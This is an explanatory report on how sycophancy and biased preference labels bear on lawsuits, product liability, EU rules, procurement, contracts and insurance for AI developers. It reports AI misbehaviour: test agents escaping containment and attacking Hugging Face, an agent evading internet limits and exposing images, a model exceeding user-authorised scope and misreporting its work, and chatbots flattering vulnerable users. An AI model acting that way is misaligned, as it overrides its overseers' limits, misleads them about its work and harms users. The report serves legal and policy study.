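On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and much of the same text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful, particularly to children. They also allege that it falsely presented ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable.

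The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and dependence. This alleged motive helps explain why the company might have tolerated flattery, but the deception claim could succeed without it. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and it was not, the statement was false whether the flattery came from preference labels, user ratings or a deliberate choice.

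Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". OpenAI also pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and called for industry-wide policies. The statement was a reply to the press rather than a legal defence, but it suggests the defence that a company can truthfully advertise safeguards that sometimes fail.

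Florida had sued first, on 1 June 2026. It accuses OpenAI of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, and it wants to hold Altman personally liable. The Innovation Attorney explains in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* that Florida's statute allows this for officers who directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for minors into its products, including age prediction and tools for parents, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

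Florida says little about feedback training in its account of how ChatGPT works. It says that training "initially consisted of supervised learning and reinforced learning from human trainers", and that ChatGPT also learns from users' conversations. It does not explain how people's choices between responses could teach a model to agree. Florida instead calls sycophancy a "feature" that OpenAI designed to draw users into longer conversations. In its own account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI describes a mistake rather than a deliberate design. Biased feedback would be consistent with either account, since a company can reward users' approval deliberately or without noticing what the model learns from it.

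Florida's complaint mentions OpenAI's behaviour specification to establish the court's jurisdiction. The state argues that OpenAI's nonprofit parent controls the business partly because it publishes the "Model Specifications" that govern its products. The complaint's section on misleading marketing relies on advertisements and other public statements.

Two of Florida's figures concern agreement. The first comes from a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" to users about ten times as often as "no". That ratio does not separate flattery from correct answers to questions whose answer is yes, a distinction Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their grader to make. The second is stronger evidence. A former OpenAI safety researcher examined the chat logs of Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery, and found that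 ChatGPT agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Much of that agreement was unwarranted because the discovery was not real, but the logs cover only one user.

Whether a company knew of a risk can also matter, especially when a state seeks penalties. In a letter to 13 AI companies, a group of state Attorneys General expressed serious concern about sycophantic outputs and defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. A company that received the letter would struggle to argue later that it had not been warned.

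Texas brought a similar case on 23 October, also naming Altman. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation and wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026).

California's suit centres instead on agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026, which broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested such models under strict control, but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing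 control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

The California case shows how a state can build a claim on a company's departure from stated rules, though it has little to do with preference data. California alleges that OpenAI's conduct departed from those rules, so it can try to prove its claim with testing records and internal policies, without establishing why the agents behaved as they did.

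### Product liability

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence, and a claim under California's unfair competition law.

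Under strict product liability, the plaintiff has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in early February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The San Francisco Superior Court's coordination order (2026) lists Raine among the cases. Coordination lets one judge manage the shared issues before trial and does not indicate whether the claims are sound. Lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October and expected them to join the others. None of the coordinated cases appears to have reached a verdict.

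**Is a chatbot a product?** Strict liability generally covers products and not services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service in its filings, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes. The leading ruling comes from a Florida case in which Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its Character.AI companion chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The decision was preliminary and took Garcia's allegations as true, although *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) presents it as a definition. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided whether the app was defective.

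A model that breaks its developer's rules could be treated as having a manufacturing defect, which American law defines as a departure from the product's intended design. A plaintiff could then win by comparing the model's behaviour with the specification, without proposing a better design. But a manufacturing defect normally affects only some units, like a cracked neck on a bottle, whereas every user of a model version gets the same weights. A developer could also argue that a behaviour specification states goals rather than a design. The Raines allege defects in the design itself.

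The California Supreme Court set out two tests for a design defect in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A plaintiff could argue that any parent would expect a chatbot not to encourage a teenager's suicide, and would need no evidence about how the model was trained. But California courts reserve this test for products whose safety ordinary people can judge from experience, and they may decide that a language model is too complex for that.

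Under the other test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers. The jury can consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Many other states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative existed.

What a plaintiff must show about the training data depends on which part of the design they attack. If the alleged defect is the lack of a safeguard that interrupts conversations about suicide, the training data may not matter. If the alleged defect is biased preference data, the plaintiff would need evidence that the labels favoured harmful agreement in the relevant kind of conversation, and that better labels would have changed the model's behaviour. The most direct evidence would come from training two models from the same reference policy, one on the original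 labels and one on labels from careful experts. This would require access to the data and model weights, which a court could order during discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says that the difficulty of tying an output to a single design choice makes both defect and causation harder to prove. Plaintiffs have mostly avoided this problem by describing the design broadly. In an Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial (2025) published by Tech Justice Law Project, Jacob Irwin alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". He could try to prove that with internal messages and product decisions instead of preference pairs.

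A developer could answer that the proposed alternative would have made the product worse. Correcting one bias sometimes increases another, and a model trained to disagree more may contradict people who are right. Evidence that a corrected model remained useful would therefore help the plaintiff rebut this defence.

Following the stated rules does not necessarily avoid liability. The Raines also challenge the Model Spec itself. They allege that OpenAI used to require ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but replaced this in 2024 with an instruction to keep the conversation going while offering support. On that theory, the model could have followed its written rules and still been defective.

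OpenAI denies liability for Adam's death. It argued in its court response that he had misused ChatGPT, had a history of mental health problems and had ignored several suggestions to seek help, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. It also cited limits on its liability. Most of these arguments concern what caused the death and would apply regardless of how OpenAI trained the model.

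### Failure to warn and negligence

A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew or could have known. In California, a manufacturer can be strictly liable for failing to warn of a danger that was knowable from the best scientific information at the time. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues documented sycophancy in five commercial assistants, including OpenAI's, which could help a plaintiff prove that the danger was knowable. The plaintiff would still have to show that a warning would probably have prevented the harm.

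Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm that resulted from the failure. A developer might be careless in collecting labels, for example by doing nothing after learning that its annotators rewarded false reassurance. It might also be careless in releasing a model without testing for a known problem. The second failure is easier to prove, because the plaintiff can compare the tests the company ran with those a reasonable company would have run.

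Courts generally allow a jury to consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, but they do not treat every breach of them as negligence. Otherwise, companies that set themselves high standards would face more liability than those with no rules. A rule against sycophancy would help show that the developer recognised the danger, and a failure to test for sycophancy would then look worse.

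Defendants often argue that the harm was not foreseeable. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument is strongest when a user conceals a plan to hurt someone else, and weaker when a user repeatedly expresses an intention to harm themselves, because the conversation then shows the danger.

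In another federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. Courthouse News reports that in April 2026 a judge refused to pause or dismiss the suit and said OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law. The decision concerned overlapping proceedings in state and federal court and did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or OpenAI was negligent.

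### A company's post-mortem as evidence

After a failure, a developer may publish an account of what went wrong, and plaintiffs have begun to use the one OpenAI published about its GPT-4o update. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had skewed towards overly supportive responses.

Courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered to prove that their content is true. But courts allow a party's own statements when the opposing side offers them, so a plaintiff can usually rely on a company's post-mortem.

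A second rule generally prevents a plaintiff from using a fix the company made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The federal version also covers product defects, but California's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version does not apply to strict liability claims. OpenAI's decisions to withdraw the update and add sycophancy tests would count as fixes. Its explanation of the cause might not, because many courts distinguish an investigation from the repairs that follow it.

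In its explanation, OpenAI admitted that it knew of the risk of sycophancy but had no deployment test for it. That admission bears directly on what the company knew and how carefully it tested. Its account of the cause was more tentative, so it would be weaker evidence that user feedback caused the sycophancy.

The faulty GPT-4o update began to reach users on 24 April 2025, almost two weeks after Adam Raine's death, so it cannot have affected his conversations. OpenAI's post-mortem could still help his parents show that the company knew about sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, but to prove that an earlier version was defective, they would need evidence about that version.

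### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Liability is simpler when a chatbot gives false information about the business that runs it. The leading case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

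The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance by the customer and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answers and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the linked page. The tribunal rejected both arguments, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

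This is a finding, unlike the American allegations, but its authority is limited because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. The loss was also easy to calculate, and the correct rule was in writing.

The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot was trained. Moffatt only had to show that its answer conflicted with the airline's policy, that he had reasonably relied on the answer and that doing so had cost him money. The case also shows that a business can be liable for a chatbot it deploys even if another company built the model.

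### The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products. A model released in November 2026 would therefore normally fall under the old rules, but a substantial later modification, including one made through a software update, can bring it under the new ones.

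The directive expressly counts software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and its recitals mention AI systems. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the recitals, information is not a product, so a developer might argue that a harmful answer is information, while the injured person would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced it. No court has yet settled this question under the new directive.

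A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and whether it continues to learn after release. If a company publishes a promise that its chatbot will direct users in crisis to help, that promise could raise the level of safety people are entitled to expect.

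Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, or the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Moffatt's loss would not qualify, because he only overpaid for a ticket.

The rules on evidence could matter most for biased labels. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include preference data, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

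A company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, although countries may restrict this defence. The defence would be hard to use for sycophancy, because researchers have measured it since at least 2023.

### The AI Act's duties on training data

Article 10 of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) deals with bias in training data more directly. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The article explicitly covers annotation and labelling.

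The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, so preference pairs for DPO should qualify. Suppose a hospital uses a system trained on such pairs to prioritise emergency patients, and the annotators preferred responses that agreed with patients who played down their symptoms. The provider would have to look for and address that bias because it could affect health, but probably would not have to do the same for a preference for bullet points.

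Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, such as those intended for recruitment, credit scoring, certain educational decisions or emergency triage, and to AI safety components in some regulated products. It does not cover a general chatbot that flatters its users unless the provider intends the chatbot for a high-risk use.

The rules for the listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

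Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had a lighter duty to keep technical documentation that describes, where applicable, how they obtained and selected their training data and what methods they used to detect identifiable biases. They do not have to prove that the labels are free of bias. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by August 2025, and some open-source models are exempt.

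The AI Act doesn't give injured people a claim for damages. But under the new Product Liability Directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A breach of Article 10 of the AI Act could therefore support a claim for compensation, if courts accept that Article 10 is such a requirement.

### Which claims require tracing harm to the labels?

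The table shows what each claim has to connect. "Labels" here means the preference labels that trained the model.

| Claim | What the claimant has to connect | Evidence about labels |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, state claim | Public statement and the facts | Not required |
| Deception, private claim | Misleading statement, reliance and loss | Not required |
| Negligent misrepresentation | False answer, reliance and loss | Not required |
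| Failure to warn | Knowable danger, missing warning and harm | Optional, to show knowledge |
| Design defect: missing safeguard | Design, conversation and harm | Not required |
| Design defect or negligence: biased labels | Labels, training, conversation and harm | Required |
| EU product liability | Defect and harm, sometimes by presumption | Depends on the alleged defect |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Data and the provider's checks on it | Required, but harm is not |

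A state that sues for deception can win by proving that a company's statement was misleading. Someone who blames biased labels for an injury has to prove that the labels favoured the harmful behaviour, that training made that behaviour more likely, that it occurred in the conversation, and that the conversation contributed to the harm.

The second link is a question of probability, because the model might have given the same answer after training on better labels. Let p_b be the probability of a harmful answer from the model trained on biased labels, and p_c the probability from the same model trained on careful labels. If better labels would only ever have prevented harmful answers, the share of harmful answers that the bias explains is

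$$\frac{p_b-p_c}{p_b} = 1-\frac{p_c}{p_b}$$

Biased labels account for more than half of a model's harmful outputs only if they more than doubled the probability of such outputs. Civil courts usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not, and some American courts look for a doubling of risk when they assess whether a chemical caused a disease. Courts could apply the same reasoning to a model, although California juries ask more broadly whether a defect was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

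In the earlier example of the tired user, at β = 1, the model trained on biased labels wrongly agrees 62% of the time, compared with 27% for the one trained on careful labels. The bias therefore explains about 57% of the harmful answers, just enough to pass the test. Measured against the reference policy, which agrees half the time, the bias would explain only about 20%. Careful labels are the better comparison if the claim is that the developer should have labelled its data differently.

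The choice of comparison affects how a court should read *Don't Blame The Preferences*. A defendant could cite its finding that most of the measured sycophancy existed before preference training. But careful preference labels might have reduced that sycophancy, and the study did not test this.

Long conversations can strengthen the causal link between biased labels and an injury. Suppose biased labels raise the chance of a harmful reply from 20% to 30%. The bias accounts for one third of harmful replies. If the injury required two harmful replies in a row, and the replies were independent, the chance of both would rise from 4% to 9%, and the bias would account for 56% of these pairs. However, replies in the same conversation are not independent, because a model that has agreed with a user once may be more likely to agree again. An expert would therefore need to test whole conversations rather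 than multiply the rates for single replies.

A claimant would have some practical advantages in a case about DPO, because the preference pairs form a fixed dataset and the developer may have kept copies of the model from before and after training. An expert could count how often the labels favoured agreement with a false belief, have other people relabel those pairs, and then repeat the training. In a system like GPT-4o's, which has several reward signals, the expert would also have to separate the effects of the signals.

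Even a clear change in behaviour after DPO would not prove that the labels caused it. A defendant could cite the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which training went wrong without bad labels, to argue that careful labelling would not have prevented the harm. The claimant might reply that the developer should have tested the model after training, which would make the case about negligent testing.

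## What does the departure cost developers and their customers?

A developer can lose money over a model's behaviour even if no lawsuit against it succeeds. It may have to hold back a product, give up a government contract or pay for insurance that excludes the problem. Companies that build on the model bear some of the same costs, and their contracts often let them recover little. Most of the documented cases involve models trained with reinforcement learning or by undisclosed methods, so they show the cost of unwanted behaviour in general rather than the cost of a biased DPO dataset.

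### Withholding a model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but cancelled the release after internal tests. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, head of safety systems Saachi Jain said that the model had improved on "laziness" but did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised and did not report well enough on its work. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that the model sometimes carried on without the user's explicit permission and tried to call outside tools.

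Neither Jain nor the news reports blamed preference labels. Annotators who see only a confident summary of finished work could reward a model for overstating what it did, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

OpenAI has not published the cost of the decision. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay to its next flagship was short. But rivals kept selling in the meantime. On the day the cancellation became public, Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the same price as its predecessor, with a claimed 30% speed increase.

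OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable model in September and said that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026). The pause followed several security incidents, including one in which an agent got round limits on its internet access and exposed users' images. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later argued for shared safety standards, partly so that more cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

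Testing for label bias costs much less than a delay of this kind. If three experts each spend ten minutes on every pair in an anchor set of 400, the work takes 200 hours and costs $20,000 at $100 an hour. Retraining and retesting a large model cost far more, so developers have a reason to check the labels before training. They still have to test the finished model, because DPO can go wrong even with good labels.

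### Selling to the US government

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal purchasing, issued the implementing rules that December. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sets out both principles:

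- **Truth-seeking.** A model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

These principles treat unintended label bias differently. If a developer doesn't know that its annotators lean to one side politically, it has not intentionally encoded their views, although an agency could still decide that the model isn't neutral. The truth-seeking principle doesn't depend on intent, so a model that confirms a user's factual mistake falls short of it whether the developer wanted flattery or the model learned it from the labels.

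The usual test for political bias could miss this failure. Vought's memo gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example, which typically ask a model the same question about opposing sides. A model that agrees with everyone would treat both sides alike and pass. To catch it, testers would have to add a user's mistaken opinion to some prompts, as the sycophancy tests described earlier do.

Agencies must put the principles into every new contract for a language model. They should also add the principles to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend the contract. National security systems are exempt, and agencies need not apply the rules to models they obtain under a free open-source licence. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

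A vendor must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users and a way for users to report bad outputs. For riskier uses, the agency can also ask about training that affects factual accuracy, the results of bias tests, and any fine-tuning by a vendor that did not develop the model. The memo discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. It doesn't mention preference labels, so a vendor could meet the minimum requirements without anyone outside the company examining its labels. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

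Under the executive order, as PolicyRisk summarises it, contracts can charge the vendor for decommissioning a model if the agency terminates for non-compliance after giving the vendor a reasonable time to fix the problem. Vought's memo supports termination when a vendor refuses to correct a failure, and tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment. But it does not repeat the decommissioning provision or define decommissioning costs. These could range from a small expense for moving staff to another model to a large one for rebuilding software around it, so a vendor needs to settle the definition before it signs.

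The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how one agency applies the rules. Since 8 May 2026, its contracting officers have had to add the clause "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles (APR 2026)" to the contracts it covers. Bidders must submit a plan for testing and reducing bias, and suppliers must disclose material updates to a deployed model. A supplier that retrains with DPO on new ratings may therefore have to report the change and have its model reassessed.

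The clause also applies to subcontractors at every tier. For example, a consulting firm that sells the department an assistant built on another company's model is responsible to the department for the model's behaviour, and must obtain matching commitments from its suppliers. For now, the department does not apply the clause to its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its laboratories.

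### How private contracts divide the risk

The consulting firm may find those commitments hard to get. Developers' standard terms include few commitments about a model's output. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 are typical, but the company revises its terms, so a buyer should check the current ones.

| Term | What the November 2023 terms provided | Effect if the model flatters a customer's users |
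|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | The customer has to show a material mismatch |
| Disclaimer | Otherwise the service comes "as is", with no promise of accuracy | A wrong answer alone breaks no promise |
| OpenAI's indemnity | Covers outsiders' intellectual property claims | Does not cover harm from bad advice |
| Customer's indemnity | Covers outsiders' claims about the customer's application | The customer may have to protect OpenAI |
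| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, with some exceptions | Large losses stay mostly with the customer |

A customer could try to bring a contract claim under the warranty by arguing that the Model Spec is part of the public documentation, so a model that breaks it does not match that documentation. OpenAI could reply, as it could in a deception case, that the Model Spec sets goals. A customer that cares about a particular rule would do better to write it into the contract with a test and a pass mark.

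Even a successful claim might recover little. If a customer pays $60,000 a year and loses $500,000 to bad advice, a cap of twelve months' fees leaves at least $440,000 unrecovered. Anthropic's commercial terms similarly include an indemnity for intellectual property claims, no warranty that outputs are accurate, and a liability cap tied to a year's fees.

Fine-tuning moves more of the risk to the customer. OpenAI added DPO to its fine-tuning service in December 2024, so a business can upload preference pairs and choose a β without running the training. Under the 2023 terms, OpenAI's indemnity excluded claims to the extent that they arose from the customer's fine-tuning or training data. That exclusion concerns intellectual property, but a customer who complained about a fine-tuned model's behaviour would also have a weaker case, since the developer could say that the customer's own data had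 changed the model.

A travel company might use DPO to train its chatbot on pairs built from customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Customers like to hear that they qualify for a refund, so the ratings would favour "yes" over a correct "no", and the chatbot would promise refunds that the company does not offer. The ruling against Air Canada suggests that the company would have to compensate customers who reasonably relied on those promises. Because the company wrote the refund policy, collected the ratings and put the chatbot on its website, it would have little basis for passing the cost to the developer.

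The company could protect itself by asking staff who know the refund policy to label some of the same pairs, and by testing the model before and after DPO on cases where the customer qualifies for a refund and cases where they don't. If it hires a contractor to do the fine-tuning, it can make payment depend on that test. It should also keep the starting model and the preference pairs, because without them nobody can later tell which party's training introduced the error.

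A company that builds on an open-weight model can recover even less of its losses from the model's developer. Olmo 3 and many other open-weight models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which excludes warranties and most liability. If the company offers its own customers a warranty, it does so at its own risk and must agree to indemnify the original contributors against claims that result from that warranty.

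### Insurance

Insurers have begun to remove some of the ordinary liability cover that a business might rely on for losses its contract leaves it to bear. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Even without these exclusions, general liability policies don't normally cover a purely financial loss such as Jake Moffatt's. Such losses fall under professional liability insurance, but the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for those policies that applies to almost any use, development or deployment of AI.

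If a policy excludes any claim arising from AI, the cause of the behaviour is irrelevant, so the insured company cannot regain cover by proving that its labels were sound. But these exclusions are optional, and a policy that doesn't mention AI may still pay, so the wording of each policy matters more than the trend.

Insurers have difficulty partly because many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a claim each year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will almost never see more than 25. If every business uses one model and a single flaw triggers all the claims, the average is still 10, but the insurer would have 1,000 claims in one year out of 100 and none in the others. Pooling policies cannot remove a risk that all the customers share, just as adding AI judges cannot correct a bias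 they have in common.

Munich Re has provided specialist cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer assesses the model first and pays if its performance later falls well below the assessed level, for instance from 95% correct answers to 85%.

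Comparing a model with its initial assessment is better at detecting deterioration than bias that was present from the start. If the initial assessment measures only general accuracy, a tendency to agree with customers' mistakes becomes part of the baseline, and no later drop in accuracy will reveal it. A company worried about sycophancy would need the assessment to include cases where the user is wrong, with a separate agreed level for those cases.

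### Do users reward sycophancy?

Correcting a bias can cost a developer money if users prefer the biased responses, and in experiments they often do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who received sycophantic responses rated them as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair their relationship with the other person.

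People also prefer agreement when they discuss politics with a chatbot. Across three experiments with 3,285 participants, *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. They also tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as biased. But the disagreeable chatbots were designed to disagree, and a model that corrects only clear mistakes might lose fewer users.

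Both studies measured reactions to brief conversations, and people who say they would use a model again may not return to it. Evidence on actual use comes mainly from OpenAI. In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times that tests before a GPT-4o update had shown that users of the new version were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI later withdrew the update. They also reported that in October 2025, after OpenAI had made ChatGPT safer, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year.

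When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Some users missed the model's warmth or had built their work around it, so the complaints do not reflect demand for flattery alone. By January 2026, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because most users did not have access to it and those who did had to select it. Still, it suggests that a small group was intensely attached to GPT-4o and that most people would not act on a preference for it.

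Users can lose trust in a model when they are able to notice its sycophancy. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), Carro had 100 people answer factual questions with help from either a standard model or one designed to agree with them. Those with the sycophantic model trusted and relied on it less. The results may differ from those of Cheng and colleagues because participants can check a factual answer but cannot look up who was right in an argument with a friend.

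This suggests that the commercial incentive depends on the product. A business that uses a model to check contracts or answer refund questions will eventually discover wrong answers and lose money on them, so accuracy is generally profitable. In a companion app or a general chatbot, the user may never notice the error, and the developer sees the extra use long before any complaint. No published study has followed users long enough to show whether sycophancy raises or lowers a developer's revenue over several years.

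The developer's own measurements can tilt the decision further, because data on daily use is available for every user within days, while the harm is rare, delayed and often borne by someone else. Suppose a more agreeable model keeps an extra 1% of 10 million subscribers, who each pay $240 a year. The company gains $24 million a year and sees the higher retention in its first A/B test. If the same model also creates a 5% yearly chance of a $500 million loss, the expected loss is $25 million a year, slightly more than the gain, but in 19 years out of 20 the company would see only the gain. These figures are invented, and a small change to any of them could reverse the result.
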